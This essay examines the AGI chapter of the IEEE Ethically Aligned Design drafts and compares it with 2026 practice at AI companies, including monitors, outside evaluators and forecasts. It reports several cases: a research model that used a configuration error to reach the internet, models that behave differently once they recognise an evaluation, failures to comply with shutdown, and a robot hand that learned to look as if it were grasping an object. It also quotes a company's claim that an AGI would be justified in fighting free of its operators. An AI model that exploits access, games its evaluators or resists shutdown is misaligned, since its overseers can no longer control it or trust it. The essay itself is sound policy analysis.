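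Developers cannot so quickly replace a whole approach to building AI, with the equipment, software and expertise that have grown up around it. The committee warned that teams might struggle to switch "development methodologies" late, and advised them to begin with one that would produce a system they could easily align. That is sensible advice if a team knows which method qualifies, but the committee did not name one, so a team in 2016 could have accepted the advice and still not known what to build.

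### Safe by design, with fail-safes behind it

The committee's rule of thumb was that potentially dangerous systems should be "safe by design", meaning that if everything went according to plan, they would be safe without any external restrictions. Its counterexample was a system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators but can't because its developers have limited the actions available to it. Such a system may never harm anyone, but its safety depends entirely on those limits.

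The committee referred readers to a related idea of Christiano's. In his essay *Scalable AI control*, Christiano aimed to narrow any gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue other values. He did not see such a gap in the systems of the time, but he was concerned with whether methods of control would keep working as AI became more capable.

The committee recommended that teams use boxes, monitors, limits on actions and tripwires (checks that respond when a system does something forbidden), but only "as fail-safes rather than as a first line of defense". The first line of defence should be a system that has no reason to get round these controls.

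The main argument for this ranking is that a barrier stops only what its builders anticipated. If a system has a reason to get past the barrier, the barrier becomes less reliable as the system becomes more capable. Otherwise, the barrier only has to deal with accidents and design errors.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is a good example of a fail-safe because the output also stops if the system itself breaks down.

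An incident in September 2026 shows why the ranking matters. EconoTimes reported that one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Monitors detected it, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. One fail-safe caught what another had missed, which supports having several, but the committee would have wanted a model that did not exploit the error.

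OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the company's approach as "defense in depth", with several layers of protection. The main heading for the research stage is about containing models, and testing their alignment comes under the next stage, when employees start to use them. That seems to reverse the committee's order, but for a practical reason. Developers don't yet know how a model in training will behave, so they need barriers before they can have much confidence in its design. The committee also wanted contained environments for potentially unsafe systems. Its ranking is better read as a statement about what developers should ultimately rely on than as a timetable.

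It is hard to tell whether a system is safe by design. The definition concerns what would happen without the restrictions, and removing them to find out would be reckless if the system might be dangerous. With the restrictions in place, a safe system and a well-contained unsafe one can behave identically. Tests that only appear to remove the restrictions are also inconclusive because, as Biyani and colleagues note, models may recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour.

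Developers can still gather evidence by looking for unsafe behaviour in many simulated settings, studying a model's internal workings, and proving results about simplified agents. Other industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any further large training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A team can therefore use "safe by design" to reject a plan that obviously depends on restrictions, but it has no reliable way to certify that a finished model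 meets the definition.

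## The recommendations on review boards, openness and shared benefit

The rest of the AGI chapter is about the people who build AI. On pages 53 to 55 of Version 1, the committee argued that researchers would face harder ethical questions as their systems became more capable, and that those systems could transform the economy and world politics. It recommended review boards for ambitious projects, open discussion of safety, protection for staff who raise concerns, and a commitment to develop superintelligence for everyone's benefit.

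### Review boards

The committee doubted that a research team could judge its own project. Unintended harm is hard to foresee, and researchers tend to be optimistic about their own work. They may also face questions outside their training, such as whether an AI system, or a being it simulates, could matter morally for its own sake.

Medicine and the social sciences deal with a similar problem by having a board review experiments on people before they begin. The committee recommended review boards for any project that aims to create very capable and autonomous AI, and referred readers to a 2013 paper that Yampolskiy, one of its members, wrote with Joshua Fox. It wanted the boards to consist of impartial experts from a range of fields, who would work with the researchers throughout the project. It also recommended that each organisation decide in advance which events would trigger a special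 review, such as a system performing far better than expected, improving itself rapidly or failing to be corrigible, for instance by resisting shutdown.

It makes sense to choose these events early because the most worrying results may look like successes. A team whose model has just beaten every forecast will probably want to continue, and can easily find reasons why the surprise is harmless. That is harder to do if the team agreed a year earlier that such a result would require a review.

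The main objection is that the boards might have no power. In the United States, a university cannot conduct federally funded research on people if its review board rejects it. The committee's boards would "support and oversee" researchers, but the chapter does not give them the power to stop a project or specify who would appoint and pay the members. The committee also recommended boards as protection against lawsuits and bad publicity, which might encourage members to put the company's interests before the public's.

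A defender could reply that advice has some force even without a veto, because a company that ignores a written warning looks worse after an accident than one that nobody warned. But the warning has this effect only if someone outside the company eventually learns of it.

### One trigger worked through

Rapid self-improvement is a less clear trigger than it sounds because it is hard to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what measuring it involves. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

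Suppose a review board at Anthropic had agreed in October 2025 to meet if the company's models began improving twice as fast as before. It would need a measure of capability, such as an index that combines many tests, and an earlier period for comparison. If the index had risen 10 points a year in the earlier period, the board would meet once it was rising 20 points a year.

METR made this kind of comparison, using March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period. The table gives METR's estimates as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

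| Estimate | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of a capability index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The board would not meet on the main estimate of 1.9. It would meet if the agreed threshold were 1.5, or if it had agreed to act whenever a doubling was plausible. So the board has to settle in advance both the threshold and how much evidence it needs. Meeting whenever a doubling is plausible seems the better rule, since an unnecessary meeting does little harm and the review can look into the uncertainty.

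The wording of a report can also hide how close a company is to a threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", so a board that had read only this version would have had no reason to meet. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

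If the board did meet, it would have to ask what caused the change. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The committee seems to have had a slightly different case in mind, since the draft refers to a system improving itself, while at Anthropic people still run the research and AI helps them produce the next model. But a board that waited for a system to improve itself with no human help might meet too late to be useful.

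A trigger tied to a test score also stops being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, since it could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

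Failures of corrigibility pose the opposite problem because minor ones are common. The shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, described earlier, produced several hundred failures to comply. A board could not hold a special review for each one, so it would need to distinguish a model that misread an order from one that understood it and carried on.

OpenAI's capability thresholds resemble such triggers. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. But the company made that judgement itself, and technical precautions followed, whereas the committee had wanted impartial experts to review the project again.

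### The boards at DeepMind and Lucid AI

The committee cited the review boards that Google DeepMind and Lucid AI already had and encouraged other companies to set up their own, but neither example is good evidence for the idea.

Google agreed to create an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. It did not publish the members' names, so outsiders could not check whether they were impartial experts. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's attempt to gain more independence, and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. These executives may know a great deal about AI, but they work for the company whose projects they review.

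Lucid AI, a small company in Texas, had a more promising design. According to Elektor Magazine's *Ethics Advisory Panel Guides AI into the World*, the company's ethics panel had its own budget, and its head answered to the chairman of the board instead of the chief executive. The company also set up the panel before it had a plan for selling its product. Kay Firth-Butterfield headed the panel and was also vice chair of the IEEE Initiative, so the draft was recommending a colleague's work.

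IEEE still mentioned Lucid in 2017 as a company that considered ethics before designing a product. Lucid has since disappeared from public view and seems to have published no review of a project. The two examples show that some companies were willing to announce boards by 2016, but they provide no evidence that a board could restrain a company.

### Outside evaluators in 2026

By late 2026 the closest thing to the committee's boards was a team of outside evaluators working inside an AI company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have access much like that of its employees, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on similar risks. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information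 in narrow categories, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models develop during training and follow the decisions about them. This is close to what the committee meant by continual engagement. A traditional board that meets a few times a year would probably miss much of what these evaluators see.

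Impartiality is harder to achieve. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its assessment of research speed, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews with staff.

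*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that this kind of arrangement is not a real check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also objected that, unlike a bank regulator, METR has too few people and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

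The reply to the concern about social ties is that few people can judge advanced AI systems, and many of them know each other. The AGI committee was a small group of specialists, so it would have recognised the problem. Excluding everyone with a connection to an AI company could leave an independent board that doesn't understand the systems it reviews. But this doesn't answer the point about authority. That September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. A company that can choose who examines it, and when, has more control over its examination than a bank does.

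The consulting firm Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays it to evaluate models and it is also a very large customer of Anthropic's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic thought the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but that neither source existed yet.

OpenAI has combined internal reviews with outside assessors. Under the approach it described in November 2026, a model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, including METR, and has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. The reviews before staff use and release come later than the committee wanted, since it asked for engagement from the start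 of a project. OpenAI also wants safety documentation before any large training run continues, which would bring scrutiny closer to the start.

The committee hoped that boards would eventually follow standards set by the industry, perhaps through the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies had founded a few months earlier. Ten years later, Anthropic wrote that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) raised questions about the state of the science behind safety tests and the field's independence.

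### Designs that do not depend on good operators

Review boards oversee researchers, but the committee also worried that a team in control of a finished, very capable AI could use it to become enormously rich or powerful while other people bore the risks. It therefore recommended designs that would turn out well "regardless of the moral fortitude" of their builders.

This conflicts with the committee's own advice on corrigibility. If operators can modify a system however they like, a malicious operator can remove whatever stops it from doing harm, including its refusal of harmful orders. But a system that resists such changes is no longer corrigible, and any mistake its designers made may become permanent.

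Another approach would be to give the system aims that nobody in the team chose directly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully. But someone would still have to write the procedure for working that out, and decide whose wishes count and how to settle disagreements. Whoever did this could act dishonestly or make a mistake.

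So no design is likely to meet the recommendation in full. Teams can follow the committee's weaker version, which asks them to "minimize the extent" to which good outcomes depend on virtuous operators. For example, a company could require two people to approve any major change to a system. If each had a 5 percent chance of being willing to abuse the system, and their choices were independent, the chance that both would be willing would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Colleagues who share an employer and a financial interest aren't independent, so the real benefit would be smaller. Choosing one of the two from another organisation would help, but such safeguards depend on the institution around the AI as much as on the AI's design.

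### Openness about safety and caution about the rest

Academic AI researchers have traditionally published their work, and the committee worried that commercial competition would weaken this habit. It recommended full openness about safety, with researchers sharing problems and good practice across companies and countries. It thought the case for openness was "not quite so clear-cut" for other research, and that teams should weigh the benefits of publication against the risks.

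It took this distinction largely from a 2016 paper by Bostrom on openness in AI development. Bostrom thought that publishing safety methods was probably good in both the short and long run. Publishing source code or scientific advances would spread the benefits of AI, but might also leave rival developers so close together that none could slow down for safety without falling behind. A company two years ahead of its rivals can spend six months on safety checks and stay in front, which a company one month ahead can't do.

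The main objection is that much research belongs to both categories. Christiano, who sat on the AGI committee, co-wrote a 2017 paper on training AI from people's judgements of its behaviour. The work was partly motivated by safety, and OpenAI later used a version of the method to make ChatGPT useful to the public. The paper would have fallen under both a rule that safety research should be open and a rule calling for caution about publishing commercially important advances.

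Most safety information is arguably easier to classify. Describing how a test failed, or a sign that a model is hiding its reasoning, helps other developers avoid harm without helping them much to build a stronger model. The split would then be a reasonable starting point, with harder cases left to judgement. But the people judging those cases often work for companies that would gain from secrecy.

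METR's assessment of Anthropic is one of these hard cases. How quickly AI is speeding up AI research matters a great deal for safety, but evidence about it could also help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the one it described in October, perhaps because METR had begun the work in August. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and list important evidence it could not discuss.

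Readers know that an outside organisation saw the evidence and roughly what it concluded, but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot weigh for themselves. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a committee of British MPs, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. White refused to give the MPs the missing material because it could speed up other developers' work.

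The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked Anthropic to provide it confidentially by 11 December. He also thought the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

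Anthropic's reason for the redactions resembles the 2016 draft's reason for caution, but the draft also recommends openness about safety, which supports Byrne's side. The draft does not say whether caution or openness should prevail when both apply to the same evidence. Confidential disclosure to people with a public duty would be a sensible compromise, since someone outside the company could check the conclusions without competitors getting the evidence, though the public would still have to trust the people given access.

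### Staff who raise concerns

The committee recommended that institutions encourage researchers to speak up if their laboratory was falling behind the world's best safety practices, and that researchers be able to tell the wider AI research community "without fear of retribution". This goes further than a confidential complaint to a manager, because employees could describe their employer's failings to people at rival companies.

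The fear was realistic. In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. An informal promise to welcome criticism would have done little to reassure employees facing that choice.

California has since given some employees legal protection through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Companies that train the most powerful AI models may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

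The law is stronger than the 2016 recommendation because an employee can enforce it in court, but it covers much less. It protects only some employees, and they cannot rely on it if they take their concerns to researchers elsewhere. It also does not cover a complaint that a team's methods are worse than the best available, unless the employee sees a violation or a serious danger.

The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects reports to authorities and, in limited circumstances, public disclosure, for instance when an earlier report brought no suitable response. This is closer to what the committee wanted, although the law still protects employees only if they suspect a breach of the law.

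Companies object that open reporting could expose trade secrets or dangerous technical details, and that a worried employee may be wrong. These are good reasons to begin with a confidential channel, but weaker reasons to have no outside channel, because the person who receives an internal complaint may be responsible for the problem. Embedded evaluators could help, since they already have permission to see confidential material and can check whether a concern is justified. But employees would lose the right to talk to them if the company that invited the evaluators in ended the arrangement.

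### The common good principle

The chapter ends with the common good principle from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which holds that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all humanity", guided by widely shared ethical ideals. The committee asked anyone hoping to build such a system to adopt this principle, and added that the work should serve "the equitable, long-term flourishing of civilization".

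The main problem with the principle of shared benefit is that almost anyone could endorse it. A company might sincerely believe that humanity benefits most if it builds superintelligence first and keeps the profits to fund further research. A government might believe the same about beating a rival. The principle leaves open how to divide the gains, which ideals count as widely shared and who decides whether a developer has kept its word.

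Bostrom suggested a way to make part of it concrete, though the committee did not mention it. A company could promise to share its profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, equally among all people. If it made 1.5 trillion dollars in profit in a year, it would distribute 500 billion, or about 60 dollars for each of the world's eight billion people. Shareholders would keep everything below the threshold, so the promise would cost them little unless the company succeeded on a scale no business ever has. The promise is also easier to make early, before anyone knows which company will have to pay.

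A company could keep such a promise by paying every person on Earth and still decide alone what a superintelligent system would do. The principle therefore needs something like the review boards and disclosure that the committee also recommended.

Some companies have written similar aims into their legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. This gives them legal room to put safety ahead of profit, but the public can't sue if they don't. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests.

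## The 2017 revision and the public comments on both drafts

The AGI chapter grew from seven pages to ten between December 2016 and December 2017. The committee kept its four issues and nearly all of its advice. It used much of the extra space to discuss topics the first draft had skipped, such as what intelligence is and when AGI might arrive. Readers of the first draft had raised both topics. Some of them thought the chapter was too futuristic to be useful, while at least one thought it was not futuristic enough.

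### Reactions to the first draft

Some early readers already knew the literature. On the online forum where the Cambridge researcher described the workshop in The Hague, one was surprised to find Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro in an IEEE document. Another was unimpressed, and compared the draft to a list of things a conscientious person should consider when building a driverless car or a program that handles personal data. The second reader could not say what IEEE should have written instead, and thought a committee might easily have produced something much worse.

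Others in the forum objected to the rest of the draft. One found parts of it laughably bad and feared that they would stop people taking any of it seriously. Another saw fashionable phrases and a strong wish to regulate, and mocked a suggestion that police officers run workshops on safe AI. Neither complaint was about the AGI chapter, but the chapter appeared alongside seven others, and readers judged them together.

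The harshest criticism came from Artificial General Intelligence Inc., a company with its own AGI research team. In a statement dated 12 January 2017, it accused IEEE of generating "nothing more than hype and fear". The company was criticizing the whole draft, but most of its arguments concern AGI. It objected that nobody had shown AGI to be close and that IEEE did not distinguish research from product development. It argued that ethical rules written for driverless cars, which plainly put lives at risk, could slow harmless academic work on AGI.

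The first objection was fair, because the committee had given no evidence about when AGI might arrive. But the committee's argument did not depend on a date. If safety is hard to add late, a team has reason to think about it early, whenever AGI might arrive. The second objection is weaker for AI than for cars, since an AI system can do damage before anyone sells it. The OpenAI model that gained internet access in September 2026 was a research model. The guide was also voluntary, so it could not have stopped anyone's research.

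The company's third argument fits badly with its first, which denied that AGI was a foreseeable danger. The third predicted that IEEE's approach would leave AGI "effectively slaved to humanity", that a truly general system would set its own goals, and that such a system might fight its way free and be justified in doing so. The company proposed giving sapient machines the rights of persons. Both the company and the committee feared that a system would resist its operators, but the committee expected the cause to be a badly designed objective, while the company expected it to be the operators' attempts at control.

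The prediction of revolt assumes that a capable machine would resent control as a person would, which is far from certain. The moral question does not depend on that assumption, because shutting down a system could wrong it if it has interests, even if engineers built it to accept shutdown without complaint. In Version 1, the committee listed the moral weight of AI systems among the problems researchers would face but did not ask whether corrigibility could conflict with that moral weight.

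### The workshops in Japan

The most varied comments on the first draft came from Japan. Arisa Ema and Katsue Nagakura organised workshops in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo in April and May 2017 to collect opinions for the June meeting in Texas. Of the 44 participants, 11 were academics in computing and related fields, 12 were academics in the humanities and social sciences, and most of the rest came from public bodies, industry and the media. The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* ("comments from participants", 2017) lists remarks one by one with each speaker's field, as the organisers did not try to write a joint position.

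Eight of the remarks are about the AGI chapter. A participant from the media found it odd that AGI came fourth of the eight subjects and would have put it last. Participants from the public sector and computing said that once the word "AGI" appeared, the discussion seemed to be about the future rather than the AI that industry was using, which made the guide less practical. An academic from the humanities or social sciences answered that the other chapters' subjects were not specific to AI, and wondered whether IEEE had included AGI to make the guide seem more about AI.

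Others defended the chapter because it responded to existing public fears, such as malicious users or a system that runs out of control after someone gives it a wrong instruction. Participants from computing and the media went further and said that runaway AI had already done real damage, citing the Greek crisis and the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They thought IEEE should state the threat openly.

The Greek example is doubtful, because that crisis grew out of public debt. Automated trading did play a part in the American "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices fell steeply and recovered much of the loss within minutes. But trading programs are narrow systems. The crash shows that automation can fail faster than people can react, which is a reason to take some of the chapter's advice seriously even if one doesn't believe that AGI is near.

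An industry participant thought a separate chapter made sense if it kept AGI apart from ordinary machine learning. The participant said that companies that wanted to adopt machine learning right away felt held back and needed IEEE to distinguish AGI from other AI. A computing academic, by contrast, thought that true AGI would be much closer to a human being and that the committee's text was too short-sighted and matter-of-fact.

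The committee had deliberately connected distant dangers to problems in existing systems, so it could not have satisfied everyone in these workshops. Readers who wanted practical help with today's products found the chapter too speculative, and a reader who wanted a discussion of human-like minds found it dull.

Several remarks about other parts of the draft also apply to the AGI committee's proposals:

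- An academic said that American-style whistleblowing would be impossible in Japan. The AGI committee wanted researchers to be able to tell the wider AI community about poor safety practice, which may be even harder in such a culture than reporting to an authority.
- An industry participant warned that an annual audit would be too slow for AI. The committee had asked review boards to stay engaged throughout a project, so this remark supports its advice.
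- One participant objected that the draft assumed goodwill, and that rules would not stop someone who intended to build malicious AI. The committee wanted designs that would turn out well even under bad operators, but it could only ask researchers to choose them.
- Participants discussing openness accepted that it could help people misuse AI, but thought it could also increase the number of people able to defend against misuse. The committee had mentioned risks and benefits of publishing without making this particular argument.

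### What the committee changed

| Subject | Version 1, 2016 | Version 2, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | AGI is a loose name for highly capable future systems | Definitions of intelligence, AGI and ASI |
| Likeness to people | No warning | A warning against treating AI as human-like |
| Arrival of AGI | No forecast | A forecast based on a survey of experts |
| Alignment | Some kinds of system may be much harder to align than others | Some AGI designs may not be alignable |
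| Safety work late in a project | "Retrofitting safety" may be difficult | Designing for safety may be much more difficult late in the lifecycle |
| Research goals | Five | Seven |
| Case for review boards | Includes protection from legal liability | Liability argument removed |
| DeepMind's board | An example to follow | A remark that little is known about it |
| Shared benefit | Bostrom's common good principle | Bostrom's principle and the Asilomar Principles |
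| Form of the proposals | Advice in paragraphs under four issues | Eight numbered candidate recommendations |

The new definitions partly meet the request for a line between AGI and other AI. The committee took its definition of intelligence from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure it by how well an agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A chess program has little intelligence by this measure, even if no human can beat it, because it achieves its goal in only one environment. The committee then defined AGI and ASI by comparison with human performance.

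A company considering a machine-learning product in 2017 could safely conclude that the product was not AGI. The definitions would be less useful for a system close to AGI, because they do not specify which tasks count or how many a system must perform well. The committee also continued to treat danger as rising gradually with capability, which implies that a company should not be less careful just because its system is not AGI.

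The warning against treating AI as human-like is relevant to two of the earlier criticisms. The committee argued that AGI need not resemble a human brain, just as aeroplanes do not resemble birds although both fly. If so, the computing academic in Japan was wrong to expect AGI to be more human than the draft suggested, and Artificial General Intelligence Inc. had no good reason to predict resentment. The warning is also a reason to avoid excessive confidence, because people cannot assume that an intelligent machine will have ordinary human decency or common sense.

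The most serious addition is the claim that some AGI designs might be impossible to align with human interests. In 2016 the committee had thought that systems developed by brute force might be "quite difficult to align". A team can respond to difficulty with more safety research, but it would need to abandon a design that is impossible to align, perhaps after years of investment. It is hard to establish which situation a team is in. Researchers could prove that a design cannot be aligned only by ruling out every method, including those nobody has invented, and they would need a reliable way to recognise success to prove that it can be. The claim is therefore a good reason to compare designs early, but it does not give a team a test for rejecting one.

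The 2017 wording about late safety work supports the same advice. "Retrofitting" suggests repairs to a finished system, while the new wording also covers a system still in development, whose developers may already have committed to an architecture and training method. The new wording is also easier to defend, since most engineers would agree that changes cost more late in a project.

### Two new research goals

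The first of the new goals was to explore how AI could learn complicated behaviour from human feedback and examples. Christiano and colleagues had described one method in the 2017 paper on training from people's judgements. A person watches pairs of short video clips of a system in action and chooses the better one in each pair. A second program learns to give the clips scores that predict these choices. If it gives clips A and B total scores of *R*(A) and *R*(B), the predicted probability that the person will prefer A is

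*e*^*R*(A) / (*e*^*R*(A) + *e*^*R*(B))

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is about 73 percent. When the person chooses differently from the prediction, the program adjusts its scores. The first system then practises behaviour that earns high scores, so nobody has to write a formula for what they want. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

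This addresses the problem of the misspecified objective but creates another, because the system learns to do what looks good to the person judging it. In one of the researchers' experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The method became standard in the industry after 2017, and developers still have to deal with this weakness.

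The second new goal was to build layers of knowledge that future systems could draw on for common sense. A robot told to tidy a room would then know that people want to keep their passports, even if they leave them on the floor. Researchers had been trying for decades to write down such everyday facts in a form that a program could use. Lucid AI, whose ethics panel the committee had praised, was selling software based on Cyc, the best-known of these projects.

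AI developers mostly took another approach. Language models learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from their training text, without a separate layer that people can read and correct. The committee was right that capable systems would need common sense, but language models hold much of it in a form that is harder to inspect. Having information about what people want also does not ensure that a system will act on it, as in the example of the robot and the vase.

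### Review boards, Asilomar and the question of influence

The committee made its proposal for review boards more candid by dropping the liability argument and admitting how little was known about DeepMind's board. However, it still gave the boards no power to stop a project.

The Asilomar Principles are 23 principles that came out of a conference in California in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, where the committee's co-chair Richard Mallah worked, organised the conference. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90 percent of the participants who responded supported it. The last principle resembles Bostrom's common good principle but adds that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization", which makes it a little harder for a company or government to interpret in its own favour.

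By citing the principles, the committee could show that the idea had support beyond one philosopher. But the principles were not a fully independent source, because many of the people involved in them belonged to the same community as the committee.

Some changes in Version 2 match critics' complaints, but the committee also had other reasons to make them. Artificial General Intelligence Inc. wrote that nobody had shown AGI to be near, and Version 2 added a forecast. A participant in Japan asked for a clear boundary around what counts as AGI, and Version 2 added definitions. The Asilomar Principles, the survey behind the forecast and the paper on human feedback all appeared between December 2016 and June 2017, so a committee updating its references would probably have added them anyway.

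Other criticisms did not lead to matching changes. The chapter stayed in fourth place, and the committee did not exempt pure research from its advice. It had good reason to include it, because its main argument was that safety should begin during research.

### How the committee described the danger

The words "existential", "extinction" and "catastrophic" do not appear in the chapter's prose in Version 1, although the committee relied on authors who used such terms freely. Yudkowsky's essay first appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Bostrom discusses human extinction at length in *Superintelligence*. The committee wrote instead that behaviour could become "increasingly dangerous" and that small defects could have "a very large impact". It also put the prospect of prosperity before the dangers.

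This makes it hard to accuse the 2016 chapter of spreading fear. It asked for more research, some debugging tools and a review board rather than predicting disaster. That restraint also suited the guide's purpose, which Ema, Nagakura and Kudo (2018), in *Design dialogue and community to discuss IEEE “Ethically Aligned Design”*, described as getting beyond excessive fear and expectations about AI and increasing innovation. Their paper reports on a second series of workshops that the Japanese organisers held to discuss Version 2.

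The committee's mild wording left readers to work out for themselves how bad the damage could get if a system acquired resources and resisted shutdown. It could range from an expensive nuisance to the end of human control. An engineer who thought the worst case was a broken factory might reasonably decide that ordinary product safety was enough. The case for slowing down, or for abandoning a design that cannot be aligned, depends on the possibility of much greater harm.

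Version 2 refers to the 23 Asilomar Principles, one of which states that planning for AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", should be in proportion to their expected impact. This wording is stronger than the committee's cautious description of the same scale of harm in 2016.

### Narrow systems and the forecast

In Version 2, the committee noted that the AI systems of the time performed well only in narrow domains. That was accurate in 2017, when the version of AlphaGo that beat the world's best Go player could not play chess, but it is no longer true. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI showed that its general-purpose models could design new proteins. A month earlier, AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that an engineer had used a model from the same family to decode an 1809 letter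 to one of Napoleon's generals.

The Remote Labor Index measures breadth more systematically. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. People can still disagree about whether such a system meets the committee's definition of AGI, but it is clearly not narrow.

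The committee said that most AI experts expected AI to surpass human-level intelligence this century. It based this on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In aggregate, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061.

The survey also asked some researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation. They gave even odds only by about 2138, more than 75 years later than the date for tasks, though the two questions seem nearly the same because an occupation consists of tasks. The committee's "this century" therefore fits only the answers about tasks. Researchers who were thinking carefully about a single future should not have given such different dates, which suggests that many of them had no firm view.

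A larger survey in 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers the same questions and got earlier dates with a similar gap. Two forecasts from 2026 differ even more. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records). The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November.

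| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2017 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds by about 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2017 | Machines can take over every occupation | Even odds by about 2138 |
| 2023 survey | Every task | Even odds by 2047 |
| 2023 survey | Every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century |
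| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |

The rows measure different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone excludes most physical work and requires AI only to beat a very good professional, so it should arrive sooner than a machine that does everything better. Yet the panel gave dates close to 2050, even after setting aside the possibility that the milestone would not arrive this century. Its members were much more cautious than the AI Futures Project.

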